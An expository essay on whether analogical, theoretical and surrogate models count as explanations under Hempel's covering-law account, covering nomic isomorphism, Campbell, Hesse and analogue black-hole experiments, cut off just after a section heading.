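# Whether analogical and surrogate models explain: the answer of covering-law accounts

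## What does a covering-law account require of an explanation?

Covering-law accounts hold that to explain a fact scientifically is to give an argument that brings it under at least one law, so that anyone who accepts the law and knows the circumstances has grounds to expect the fact. Karl Popper, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel all defended versions of this view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* entry credits Carl Hempel with the most detailed and influential statement. The phrase "covering law" comes from William Dray, who questioned whether explanations in history fit the pattern.

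In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel limits explanations to answers to questions of the form "Why is it the case that p?", where p is a sentence that the questioner already takes to be true. This excludes other things people call explaining, such as explaining the rules of a contest, the meaning of an inscription, or how to repair a radio. Hempel also distinguishes these why-questions from requests for evidence. A doctor who cites the post-mortem gives a good reason to believe that a patient died of a heart attack, but does not explain why the heart failed. However, Hempel holds that whatever explains p would also give someone who did not yet know that p a reason to believe it.

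### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divide an explanation into the explanandum, the sentence that describes what needs explaining, and the explanans, the set of sentences that explain it. The explanans contains general laws and usually statements of particular fact, though deriving one law from a wider law may need none. A deductive-nomological (D-N) explanation is a valid deduction of the explanandum from the explanans. "Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

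```
L1, L2, ..., Lr     general laws              } explanans
C1, C2, ..., Ck     particular facts          }
-------------------------------------
E                   what needs explaining       explanandum
```

Later in the same book, Hempel uses the example of a copper rod that gets longer when heated. The explanans contains one law, that all copper rods lengthen when they get hotter, and two facts, that this rod is copper and that it got hotter. The explanandum, that this rod lengthened, follows from these.

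Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on an argument of this kind. One is that the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, which it does here. Another is that the explanans must contain a law that the deduction needs. Without the law about copper, the remaining premises describe a hot copper rod and imply nothing about its length. The law is required because a valid deduction can fail to explain anything. Hempel gives the example of soap bubbles that swelled and then shrank under the rims of freshly washed glasses. One can validly infer "the bubbles first expanded" from "the bubbles first expanded and then receded", but this does not explain why they expanded. The law also makes the particular facts relevant, since without it the heating of the rod is only an earlier event.

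Next, the explanans must have empirical content, meaning that some experiment or observation could in principle test it. Hempel and Oppenheim acknowledge that requiring a valid deduction already guarantees this, because premises that imply an observable fact can be tested by checking that fact. They list the condition separately because some well-known proposals violated it. For example, some biologists had attributed the development of organisms to a "vital force" without stating when or how strongly it acts. This proposal failed the condition because it included no laws for the force, not because the force is invisible. Gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have laws for how strong they are and how bodies move in them.

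The last condition is that every sentence in the explanans must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence, but rejected this because an explanation based on a well-supported theory would then stop being correct when later findings overturned the theory. It seems more natural to conclude that the explanation had never been correct. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel found this argument weaker than it had seemed, since "correct" may mean either true or well supported by the available evidence. He therefore distinguished three kinds of explanation. A true explanation has a true explanans, a confirmed explanation has an explanans that a given body of evidence supports to some degree, and a potential explanation is an argument that meets all the other conditions, whether or not its premises are true.

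The notion of a potential explanation is useful because scientists need to ask whether an untested theory would account for a puzzling result if it were true. Historians of chemistry can also grant, as Hempel does, that the discarded phlogiston theory gave a potential explanation of certain aspects of combustion. Truth was thus no longer part of the definition of an explanation's form and became a further standard that an explanation may or may not meet. I-S explanations, discussed below, complicate this distinction.

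A D-N argument explains a sentence, never an event in all its detail. Suppose, as Hempel does, that the copper rod was under tension while it was being warmed. Its lengthening then has two D-N explanations, one from the law about heat and one from a law about stress, and he accepts both. But if the explanandum is that the rod lengthened by so many millimetres, neither argument is enough, and the explanation needs a quantitative law for the joint effect. An eruption of Vesuvius likewise has no complete explanation, because it has endlessly many aspects, and there is a definite question to answer only when someone picks out one of them in a sentence.

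Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether the explanandum is already known when someone constructs the argument. Critics attacked this claim more than any other part of the account, partly because some arguments appear to meet all the conditions but explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* entry describes one such argument, which deduces a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow.

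### What makes a generalisation a law

The schema requires a law, and a true sentence that begins with "all" is not necessarily one. Hempel's example is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". If this is true and Harry Smith is on the board, it follows that he is bald. The argument has the same form as the one about the rod, but it doesn't explain why he is bald.

One difference, which Hempel takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that laws support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in an unheated cylinder would have expanded if someone had warmed it. The generalisation about the school board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker, who is not a member, would be bald if he joined.

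A law must also be more than a summary of cases. "Each of the objects a, b and c has property P" is general in form but logically equivalent to three separate statements: a has P, b has P, and c has P. For Hempel, such a sentence can neither explain why a has P nor support a counterfactual. This requirement concerns the sentence's meaning and sets no minimum number of actual cases. Newton's laws imply a result about double stars whose two components have exactly equal mass, and that result is a law even if the universe contains only one such pair or none. The sentence about the school board is not a law, but it meets this requirement because it does not name the members.

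A law may mention a particular object, as Galileo's law of free fall mentions the earth. Hempel and Oppenheim allow for such cases by distinguishing fundamental laws, which mention no particular thing, from derivative laws, which may do so if they follow from fundamental ones. In their example, it is an accident that every apple in a certain basket is red, but the statement that all sixteen ice cubes in the tray of a certain refrigerator are colder than ten degrees centigrade might count as a law. It too is about a handful of objects in one place, but it follows from wider laws. By 1965 Hempel was less sure that every acceptable law about a particular object follows from fundamental ones.

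These conditions do not add up to a definition of a law. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, shows the problem with two generalisations: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Suppose both are true. They have the same form, neither has a restricted scope, and neither mentions a particular thing. Yet the sentence about uranium is a matter of law, because a sphere that large would far exceed the critical mass, while the sentence about gold is true only because nobody has made one. One can distinguish them by asking which supports counterfactuals, but answering that seems to require already knowing which is a law. Salmon found that four decades of work had not removed this circularity, and Hempel himself conceded that he had no fully satisfactory characterisation of laws. This weakens the account but does not make it unusable.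 In most cases people can tell a law from an accident by the counterfactuals they are prepared to assert, and a generalisation that amounts to a finite list is not a law, whatever the right definition turns out to be.

### Explanation from statistical laws

Many of the laws that scientists use hold only for the most part. John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, takes a large dose of penicillin and recovers. There is no law that everyone who takes penicillin for such an infection recovers, only one that a high proportion do. Hempel sets out the explanation as follows, where R stands for recovery, S for a severe streptococcal infection, P for treatment with penicillin and j for Jones's illness:

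```
p(R, S and P) is close to 1
j is a case of S and P
===============================  [makes practically certain]
j is a case of R
```

This is an inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation. The double line marks the difference from the D-N schema, which is that the premises make it highly probable that Jones recovered but do not imply it. That probability belongs to the relation between premises and conclusion, so "Jones very probably recovered" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the evidence on which the probability is based.

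Hempel requires the probability in a statistical explanation to be "fairly close to 1", but he names no threshold because he thinks any particular figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. A fair coin's probability of one half therefore doesn't explain why a single toss lands heads. It can help to explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since that outcome has a probability above 0.95. Some critics replied that a statistical law never explains an individual case, because the premises could all be true and the event still not occur. Hempel answered that this would rule out much accepted science, including the Mendelian account of flower colours in peas. He preferred to recognise statistical explanation as a second type with its own logic.

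That logic has a defect that deductions do not have. Suppose Jones's streptococci belong to a penicillin-resistant strain, and hardly anyone infected with it recovers on the drug. Then a second argument, of the same form and with equally true premises, makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover. A similar argument is available if he is over eighty with a weak heart and such patients seldom recover. So whatever happens to Jones, someone could produce a statistical "explanation" of it afterwards.

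Hempel blocks this with the requirement of maximal specificity. An I-S explanation places the case in some class F, and a law gives the outcome the probability r in that class. If the premises of the explanation, together with everything scientists accept at the time, place the case in a narrower class within F, they must also imply that the outcome has probability r in that narrower class. The only exception is for probabilities that hold by arithmetic alone, such as the probability of 1 for recovery among patients who recovered. So a doctor who knows that Jones's strain is resistant cannot explain his recovery by the general success rate of penicillin. Knowing that he has blue eyes would not rule out that explanation, provided that accepted science implies that eye colour makes no difference.

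The requirement of maximal specificity prevents two arguments, both with premises that scientists accept, from giving high probabilities to contradictory conclusions. Suppose one argument gives Jones's recovery a probability r₁, close to 1, because he belongs to class F, and another gives his non-recovery a probability r₂, also close to 1, because he belongs to class H. Accepted information then places him in the class of things that are both F and H. If both arguments are maximally specific, recovery has probability r₁ in that joint class and non-recovery has probability r₂. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so r₁ + r₂ = 1. Two probabilities close to 1 cannot add up to 1, so at least one of the arguments must violate the requirement.

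Hempel accepts the drawback that whether a statistical argument counts even as a potential explanation of a particular event depends on what people know at the time. I-S explanations of events therefore cannot be called true regardless of whether anyone has discovered them, as D-N explanations can.

### Abbreviated and partial explanations

People rarely cite laws when they explain something. A cook who is asked why the butter melted might answer that she put it in a hot pan. Hempel regards this as an elliptical explanation, because it omits a law that both speakers take for granted. He considers the omission harmless, since adding the law would give a full deduction, and compares it to the way mathematicians skip steps in a proof.

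Other explanations are incomplete in a way that tacit background assumptions cannot fix. Hempel's example is a slip of the pen that Sigmund Freud found in his own notes. Beside the correct date in September, Freud had written "Thursday, October 20th". He had just come back from holiday to find few patients, and one had written to say she would arrive on 20 October. He attributed the slip to a wish that the month in between were already over. Hempel adds a law, roughly that when a person with a strong wish makes a slip, the slip will take a form that expresses the wish. Even with that law, the premises imply only that Freud would make some slip that expressed his wish, not that he would write that date in that place. Freud's explanation shows why the slip fell into a wide class, but not why it fell into the narrow class that the explanandum describes.

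Hempel calls an explanation partial when it shows only that an event belongs to a wider class than the one to be explained. The wider that class is by comparison, the weaker the explanation. A partial explanation may be worth very little, because anyone who can explain why a thing is F can also explain why it is "F or G", and so formally has a partial explanation of why it is G, for nearly any G. Hempel objects that many psychoanalytic and historical accounts pass for explanations of a specific event when they account only for the wider class. He uses the term "explanation sketch" for a still vaguer account that only indicates where the laws and facts might lie.

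### Logic and the listener

Hempel distinguishes whether facts explain an event from whether they satisfy a particular listener. In an example he takes from a newspaper, a man was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter, until somebody told him that the set stood directly under the thermostat, so its warmth switched the heating off. Hempel allows that this remark was all the man needed. Someone who had never heard of thermostats would have needed more, and somebody else might have been content with less. What satisfies a person depends on what that person already knows, expects and cares about. Hempel calls these matters pragmatic and holds that they are worth studying. Whether the facts explain the cold depends instead on how thermostats work, and the answer is the same for everyone.

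Hempel's model is again mathematical proof. A beginner may find a faulty argument convincing and a sound one unintelligible. Psychologists can study these reactions, but logicians can define proof without mentioning anyone's state of mind. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that was equally independent of psychology. He did not claim to have shown that such a concept must exist. He thought his construal could not be strictly proved, and asked readers to judge it by how well it clarifies the explanations scientists actually give.

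For Hempel, an explanation need not reduce the strange to the familiar, though the idea that it must is old and attractive. Scientists have worked hard to explain things that everyone has known since childhood, often using ideas that almost nobody finds familiar. The darkness of the night sky, for example, seems to need no explanation. Yet in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued from a few plausible assumptions, including that the universe at large does not move, that the whole sky should be bright day and night. The explanation Hempel cites appeals to the expansion of the universe, which is much less familiar than the darkness it explains.

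Familiarity is not sufficient for explanation either. In some cases, Hempel remarks, "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". For example, some writers tried to account for supposed cases of telepathy by proposing that human minds are like islands, separate above the water and joined beneath it in a common subconscious. The picture is easy to grasp and may leave a listener feeling that the mystery has gone. But it doesn't indicate when telepathy should occur or between whom, so no observation could count against it, and it contains no law from which any instance would follow.

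People often answer a why-question by describing something other than the thing they were asked about, or a simpler version of it. Three kinds of model used in this way can be tested against these conditions. An analogical model is a different system whose laws have the same form as some laws of the system under study, as when a teacher accounts for the current in a wire by describing water in a pipe. A theoretical model is a theory of limited scope about the system itself, and its makers often know it is simplified. An example is a theory of gases that treats molecules as points without size. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a machine learning system to account for its predictions, such as a short list of rules that reproduces most of a bank's automated loan decisions.

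## Does an analogy explain anything?

Many nineteenth-century physicists accounted for electricity, magnetism and light by describing machines that behave similarly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated this as the test of understanding. "If I can make a mechanical model I can understand it," he said in 1884, and he added that without a complete model he could not. Oliver Lodge filled an 1889 book on electricity with such machines. He asked readers to imagine all of space filled with a jelly containing a liquid. Conductors are holes and pipes in the jelly, an electrical machine is a pump, a charge is an excess or shortage of liquid, and a discharge is the jelly bursting. Lodge acknowledged that the real processes might be unknown, but he thought this picture would give readers a better grasp of them than equations alone.

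Hempel reads both men as defending a version of the idea that explaining means reducing the strange to the familiar. In their version, the familiar thing must be a mechanism that obeys the laws of mechanics.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem was exasperated by such models. He complained in 1906 that Lodge's book was full of cords running over pulleys, tubes pumping water and toothed wheels. He had expected the abode of reason, but "we find ourselves in a factory". A French reader had to work hard to understand the apparatus and then work out how it resembled the theory. Duhem thought that physicists should aim at precise mathematical theories from which they can deduce the established laws, and that mechanical models contribute nothing to that aim. He also blamed the models on a type of mind that he called "ample, but shallow" and typical of English scientists, as quoted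 in Ariew and Barker's *Duhem on Maxwell* (1986). The remark about the English is only an insult, but Hempel takes up the complaint that the models contribute nothing and asks what a mechanical model achieves.

### Laws with the same form

According to Hempel, someone who compares an electric current to flowing water claims only that some laws about the two have the same form. By Poiseuille's law, when a fluid moves at moderate speed through a fairly narrow round pipe, the volume that passes each second is proportional to the difference in pressure between the ends. By Ohm's law, the charge that passes through a metal wire each second is proportional to the difference in electric potential, or voltage, between the ends. In both cases, doubling the length halves the flow if the difference between the ends stays the same.

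| | Fluid in a pipe | Current in a wire |
|---|---|---|
| What flows each second | volume, V | charge, I |
| What drives the flow | pressure difference, p₁ − p₂ | potential difference, v₁ − v₂ |
| Basic law | V = c (p₁ − p₂) | I = k (v₁ − v₂) |
| Effect of length | c = c′ / l₁ | k = k′ / l₂ |

Replacing each physical term in the laws for the pipe with its counterpart gives the laws for the wire, and the reverse replacement works equally well. Hempel calls this a nomic isomorphism ("nomic" means having to do with laws). The two sets of laws must share their logical and mathematical structure, but their physical terms, including constants such as viscosity, may differ. The definition is not limited to mechanical models, so it also covers electrical and chemical ones.

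The match between pipes and wires breaks down when the radius r changes:

```
V = π r⁴ (p₁ − p₂) / (8 s l₁)      s = viscosity of the fluid
I = π r² (v₁ − v₂) / (q l₂)        q = specific resistance of the metal
```

Doubling the radius of the pipe multiplies the flow by 16, while doubling the radius of the wire multiplies the current by only 4. In both cases the cross section becomes four times as large. But the wall of a pipe slows the fluid near it, and more of the fluid in a wider pipe is far from the wall, so the average speed also rises fourfold. A steady current has no such drag at the surface of the wire and spreads evenly over the cross section.

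It is therefore incomplete to say that water in a pipe is an analogical model of current in a wire. For Hempel, one system is an analogical model of another with respect to two particular sets of laws. Water in a pipe is such a model for the laws about driving force and length, but not if the sets also include the laws about radius.

Two laws can also be given the same form rather easily. If the wire's radius is matched with the square of the pipe's radius, and the metal's specific resistance with eight times the fluid's viscosity, the two long formulas have the same form again. Hempel's definition does not rule this out, although hardly anyone would find the comparison natural. *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (published online 2022) uses examples from physics to argue that philosophers have made too much of logical structure and similarity of form, and that they should also distinguish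 models from analogies. This is a fair criticism of nomic isomorphism as an account of what makes an analogy good. It does not support the view that analogies explain, because Hempel's argument relies only on the point that a comparison between two fields depends on laws in both.

The definition also undercuts Duhem, who scorned mechanical models but praised analogies such as Georg Ohm's extension of the laws of heat conduction to electricity. Hempel replies that both kinds of comparison rest on nomic isomorphisms and differ only in the precision and scope of the shared laws. Kelvin needed one mechanical model of a molecule for the elasticity of crystals, another for the separation of light into colours, and a third for the rotation of polarised light. The mathematics of waves, by contrast, applies to parts of mechanics, optics and quantum mechanics, and physicists can deduce many further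 laws from it.

### The dispensability argument

Hempel then asks what an analogy contributes to an explanation, even a precise analogy with a wide scope. His argument has four steps.

1. Someone wants to explain phenomena in a new field by comparing it with an old field whose laws, L₁, are already known. The comparison holds only if the new field has laws, L₂, of the same form.
2. So the person must first find L₂.
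3. With L₂ and the particular facts, the person can explain the new phenomena directly, without mentioning L₁.
4. The comparison with L₁ is therefore no part of the explanation, and the person can always leave it out.

Suppose an electrician doubles the voltage across a wire, and an apprentice asks why the current doubled. The electrician answers that water flows twice as fast when the pressure doubles. This fails as a D-N argument because Poiseuille's law is about fluids, and nothing about wires follows from it. The electrician could add that currents obey a law of the same form, with voltage in place of pressure. But that added sentence is Ohm's law in other words, and the conclusion follows from it alone. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to include a law that the deduction needs. This deduction doesn't need the law about water, so the explanation of the current would still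 stand if physicists discovered that water disobeys Poiseuille's law.

The argument applies equally to analogies outside physics. Stéphane Leduc, a French biologist, grew chemical structures in solution that looked strikingly like plants and animals. In 1911 he reported that these "osmotic growths" absorbed substances selectively, altered them chemically, gave off waste, grew, and responded to changes around them. Scientists used such results against the vitalists, who held that no purely physical and chemical system could grow, feed or repair itself. Hempel accepts that the growths refute this claim, since a claim that something is impossible fails if there is a single counterexample.

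But refuting the vitalists does not explain how plants grow. According to Hempel, Leduc did not state any chemical laws that would account for the plantlike shapes of his own growths, let alone show that the same laws shape real plants. The similarities are also very vague. Leduc's growths and real plants both grow, decay and exchange material with their surroundings, but no particular plant's shape follows from these generalisations. The analogy between water waves and electromagnetic waves is much less vague, because it rests on two extensive mathematical theories. Even so, a physicist can explain how a radio wave spreads with the electromagnetic theory alone.

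James Clerk Maxwell, who formulated the equations of electromagnetism, might have objected to leaving the analogy out. He too defined a physical analogy as a partial similarity between the laws of two sciences, but he wrote in the 1850s that physicists who work with formulas alone "entirely lose sight of the phenomena to be explained". Bokulich's *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy* describes analogy as Maxwell's middle path between a bare formula and a physical hypothesis. He feared that a hypothesis could make a physicist blind and rash. Maxwell pictured Michael Faraday's lines of force as thin tubes carrying an incompressible fluid, and warned readers that this fluid was "merely a collection of imaginary properties".

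Maxwell was right that symbols alone explain nothing, but Hempel's argument does not require that they do. Bokulich distinguishes three ways to read an equation. On the first, it is a string of symbols. On the second, which Maxwell called its embodied form, the symbols stand for general kinds of physical quantities and relations that many different systems could have. On the third, the equation is a claim about one particular system. Removing the water from the explanation of a current leaves Ohm's law as a claim about wires. This is the third reading, the only one on which the law can be a true premise about the wire.

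Maxwell's own work also shows that a physicist can develop a theory where an analogy no longer applies. Hempel notes that the comparison with fluid in tubes covered a great many electric and magnetic phenomena, but that Maxwell could not extend it to what Faraday called the electro-tonic state, for which he wrote a purely mathematical theory.

### What analogies are useful for

Hempel still finds three uses for analogies in science, but none of them makes an analogy part of an explanation.

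Analogies save work when two fields have laws of the same form, because anyone who has deduced a consequence in one field can carry it over to the other by changing the terms. Gravitational, electric and magnetic forces all weaken with the square of the distance, and Carl Friedrich Gauss used this to develop one mathematical theory for all forces of that form. Engineers can likewise design a large water-pumping system by experimenting on a small, cheap electrical circuit, but they must know where the analogy stops holding. To stand in for a pipe of twice the radius, the circuit needs a part that carries 16 times the current at the same voltage, and engineers learn that number from Poiseuille's law. The circuit saves them a lot of arithmetic and building, but only if they already have the law that explains the flow.

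Analogies also help a learner grasp new laws by relating them to familiar ones. Kelvin and Lodge valued analogies chiefly for this. Hempel counts this benefit among the pragmatic aspects of explanation because it depends on what the learner already knows. An apprentice who has never seen a pump may gain nothing from the water comparison.

Hempel thinks the most important use of analogies is in discovery. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and his colleague Julian Bigelow compared some voluntary movements to a machine that corrects itself by negative feedback. Engineers knew that such machines can break down in wild oscillations, so the two men asked whether people ever do the same. They found a similar breakdown in purpose tremor, in which a patient reaching for an object overshoots it and then swings uncontrollably back and forth. Maxwell, too, seems to have reached his equations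 through mechanical analogies. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann said that Maxwell was praised for his theory mainly because of his skill in devising such analogies.

Maxwell used fluids to study electromagnetism, and Hermann von Helmholtz did the reverse. In 1858, as Bokulich recounts, he derived three theorems of fluid dynamics that physicists still accept by imagining magnetic masses and electric currents in place of whirling liquid. But the liquid contained no magnetic masses or electric currents, so an explanation of why it whirls as it does has to use the theorems about fluids.

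Kelvin pictured molecules as nested metal spheres joined by springs to account for the way matter absorbs light. Hempel says that asking Kelvin for evidence of the springs would have been beside the point, since he did not claim that molecules contain any. The kinetic theory of heat also uses a familiar comparison, in which gas molecules move and collide like elastic billiard balls. But physicists do claim that these molecules exist, and they state their number, masses and speeds. It makes sense to ask for evidence of these claims, and physicists can provide it. The kinetic theory is therefore a theory about the gas itself, not an analogical model, and it may explain even if some of its assumptions are simplified.

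### Campbell's claim that theories need analogies

The English physicist Norman Campbell gave analogy a much larger role. He thought a theory's main purpose was to explain laws by deduction, which is close to Hempel's view. But Campbell insisted in 1920 that a theory must also display an analogy to known laws, and that without one it would be "completely valueless and unworthy of the name". He rejected the idea that scientists need the analogy only while constructing the theory.

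Campbell divided a theory into a hypothesis and a dictionary. The hypothesis is a set of statements about the theory's own ideas, such as invisible particles. The dictionary translates some of these statements into ones an experimenter can check. *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)* notes that some of the ideas need no entry in the dictionary.

To support his claim, Campbell invented a theory that implies a real law but is plainly worthless. Its hypothesis concerns four quantities, a, b, c and d. It states that a and b are constant and that c always equals d. The dictionary connects these quantities with a piece of pure metal, where R is the metal's resistance and T its absolute temperature:

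```
R = (c² + d²) a
T = cd / b

Since c = d:   R / T = 2c²a ÷ (c² / b) = 2ab = constant
```

The theory implies that the ratio of a pure metal's resistance to its absolute temperature is constant, which Campbell treated as an established law. He said a schoolboy could produce theories like this all day. He considered the theory absurd because its hypothesis has no analogy to any known law.

Hempel agrees that the theory is worthless but thinks Campbell gives the wrong reason. The theory has no testable consequences except the law it was designed to produce and whatever follows from that law alone. A worthwhile theory implies many laws, often corrects the ones scientists started with, and shows that they all follow from a few wider regularities.

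To test the two diagnoses against each other, Hempel constructs a second theory, this time with an analogy. It also has four quantities, related by c = k₁a/b and d = k₂b/a, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The dictionary identifies c with the resistance R of a piece of pure metal and d with 1/T. Then R/T = cd = k₁k₂, so the theory implies the same law as before. Both equations resemble Ohm's law, in which current is also one quantity divided by another, yet nobody would take this theory seriously either.

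The second theory shows that an analogy is not enough to make a theory worthwhile, but not that a theory can do without one, which Campbell denied. To support that further claim, Hempel relies on the history of physics. In Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without losing energy, which is impossible under the older laws of electrodynamics. Later quantum theory moved even further from familiar laws and explained and predicted more. A follower of Campbell could point out that Bohr's electrons still resemble planets and that quantum mechanics still contains equations for waves, so the history does not prove that a good theory could lack analogies altogether. But if analogy gave theories their value, it would be odd that quantum theory became more powerful as its analogies became weaker.

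Campbell also wrote that an analogy is "a function of the contemplating mind", and that a comparison may affect one person's mind but not another's. Hempel took this as a concession that analogy depends on the listener's psychology, and he did not think something so personal could be indispensable to an objective theory.

### Hesse's defence of analogy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave a stronger defence in *Models and Analogies in Science*. One chapter is a dialogue between a follower of Campbell and a follower of Duhem. The 1966 edition also includes her essay "The Explanatory Function of Metaphor", in which she argues that the deductive account of explanation needs amending.

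As part of her case, Hesse says that a main function of an analogy is to suggest extensions of a theory, because scientists know more about the analogy than about the theory's own subject (quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*). *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) explains her terms. The positive analogy is the known similarities between two things, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the better-known thing that the other may or may not share. The neutral features are the ones worth investigating.

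Hesse's simplest example compares the earth with the moon. Both are spheres, which is part of the positive analogy. The earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, which is part of the negative analogy. The question is whether the moon, like the earth, has human inhabitants. Bartha lists three conditions that Hesse set for a good argument by analogy. The two things must have observable similarities, the features within each must be causally connected, and no known difference may involve an essential feature. The argument for people on the moon fails the last condition if people need air.

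Suppose a physicist knew how pressure and length affect the flow in a pipe, and knew that voltage and length have matching effects on the current in a wire, but had never varied a wire's thickness. Radius would then belong to the neutral analogy. The analogy would suggest that doubling the wire's radius multiplies the current by 16. This would be worth testing, and the physicist would find that the current increases by a factor of 4. The analogy would have been useful because it led to the experiment, but only the experiment could supply the law.

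Hempel's argument begins after someone has found the laws of the new field, while Hesse is concerned with how scientists find them. The argument still bears on her point. Hempel had already granted that analogies guide discovery, and he could accept everything in the last two paragraphs. A scientist who uses an analogy to extend a theory arrives at a new statement about the new field. If the statement is true and general, it can explain phenomena there; otherwise, the analogy has led to a mistake.

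An analogy can give some reason to believe a hypothesis as well as suggest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* discusses how archaeologists interpret marks on old pots. Potters in Peru today make such marks to identify their own work when several of them share a kiln. That is a reason to think the earlier potters did the same, and with no one left to ask, it may be the only kind of reason available, though archaeologists dispute this. But Hempel's distinction between evidence and explanation applies here too. If the earlier potters marked their pots to tell them apart, their wish to do so explains the marks, and the practice in Peru is evidence for that explanation rather than part of it.

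Hesse's other argument is harder to answer because it concerns what theories mean. A D-N explanation often starts from laws about unobservable things and ends with a statement about something observable, so it needs rules that connect the theory's terms with observable things. As Bartha recounts, Hesse found these rules problematic and denied that there are two separate languages to connect. In her view there is one observation language, which people keep extending by metaphor. When physicists say that gas molecules "collide", they are extending a word for what billiard balls do.

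Hesse drew on the philosopher Max Black, who held that nobody can translate a metaphor fully into literal words, and that each of the two things it compares affects how people understand the other. According to Botha, adopting this view led Hesse to modify the deductive account fundamentally. The distinction between observational and theoretical terms became relative, and the distinction between literal and metaphorical language became pragmatic.

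If Hesse is right, the third step of the dispensability argument is less secure than it looks. That step assumes that a person who has found the laws of a new field can state them without the analogy. This is plausible for Ohm's law. The word "current" began as a comparison with water, but an electrician can now measure current with a meter without thinking about water. It is less obvious for a word like "collide" when it describes molecules that nobody can watch. Hempel could reply that a word's origin does not matter once measurements and laws settle how scientists use it. Hesse would then have to show that the comparison still contributes to the word's meaning. She acknowledged that "we are far from understanding this process", so her essay leaves the dispute open.

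Her view also creates a problem for arguments in general. If a comparison gradually changes the meanings of its words, a word may mean one thing in a premise and another in the conclusion, making the argument invalid. Bartha describes how, by 1974, Hesse herself had come to see a conflict between her theory of meaning and her hope for a logic of science.

However, none of this would make the water explain the current. Even if physicists could not state the kinetic theory without a billiard-ball metaphor, the theory would still explain the pressure of a gas by general statements about its molecules. Hesse's amendment changes how those statements get their meaning, but it doesn't replace them with statements about billiard balls. Someone who knew every law of billiards but no laws about gases could not explain why a heated gas pushes harder on its container. Hesse gives a reason to doubt that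 scientists can remove analogy from the language of every theory, but this is compatible with Hempel's view that an analogical model explains nothing by itself.

### Experiments on stand-ins for black holes

Physicists have recently used analogies to test claims about things they cannot reach, a purpose Hempel did not discuss. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, this radiation would be far colder than the background radiation that fills space, so astronomers have no realistic prospect of detecting it. In 1981 William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in a moving fluid. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot travel upstream, just as light cannot escape a black hole. Physicists call such a system a "dumb hole", where "dumb" means mute.

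Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, describes how a field grew out of this proposal. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the quantum form of Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, distinguish this spontaneous radiation from stimulated radiation, which an experimenter sets off by sending waves towards the horizon. Some other dumb holes can imitate only the stimulated kind.

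Philosophers disagree about whether such results can support Hawking's claim about black holes. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that they can. They accept the usual view that a mere analogy confirms nothing, but hold that an analogue experiment can confirm something if there are independent reasons to treat the fluid and the black hole as systems of the same kind. One such reason would be universality, meaning that the effect does not depend on the fine details of what a system is made of. This matters because Hawking's calculation relies on waves so short that known physics may not apply to them. If the radiation appears whatever happens at very short distances, the difference between atoms in a condensate and spacetime near a black hole may not matter. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), which the three wrote with Hartmann, uses probability theory to estimate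 how much support an analogue experiment could provide.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich reply that analogue experiments neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. They consider the argument circular because a result from a fluid is relevant only if the equations that fit the fluid also fit a black hole, and whether they do is part of what physicists want to find out. The first step of the dispensability argument also applies here, since the comparison depends on laws in the field under study, and nobody has been able to test those laws for black holes.

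*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) argues that, unless physicists make implausibly strong empirical assumptions, the inference from analogue experiments to black holes is an ordinary generalisation from instances, and a weak one. Seeing the effect in a few kinds of fluid gives a little reason to expect it in other systems with horizons, but black holes differ from those fluids in many ways. This seems the most reasonable position unless there is independent evidence that the effect is universal. A successful experiment does show that the calculation works in at least one physical system.

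If the experiments confirm Hawking's prediction, they would give evidence that black holes radiate, but they would not explain why. The explanation would be Hawking's derivation from quantum theory and the shape of spacetime around the hole, and none of its premises mentions a condensate. The experiments could at most give physicists more confidence in some of those premises.

Universality would not change this. Suppose physicists established a law that every system with a certain kind of horizon radiates, whatever it is made of. They could then give a covering-law explanation of why black holes radiate, by deducing it from that law and the fact that black holes have such a horizon. The law would explain the radiation, but the condensate would only be another instance of the law. It would no more explain why the black hole radiates than the lengthening of one heated copper rod explains the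 lengthening of another.

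## Can a theory known to be simplified or false explain?

A simplified theory, unlike an analogy, describes the system being explained. Kelvin never claimed that molecules contain springs, but a physicist who treats gas molecules as points without size makes a false claim about them, because real molecules have a size. The dispensability argument doesn't apply here. Ohm's law still explains the current if an electrician stops mentioning water, but no law is left to explain the pressure of the gas if the physicist drops the theory of point molecules. The problem for simplified theories is Hempel and Oppenheim's truth condition, which requires every sentence in an explanans to be true. People who build such theories often know that theirs are not true.

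### Theoretical models

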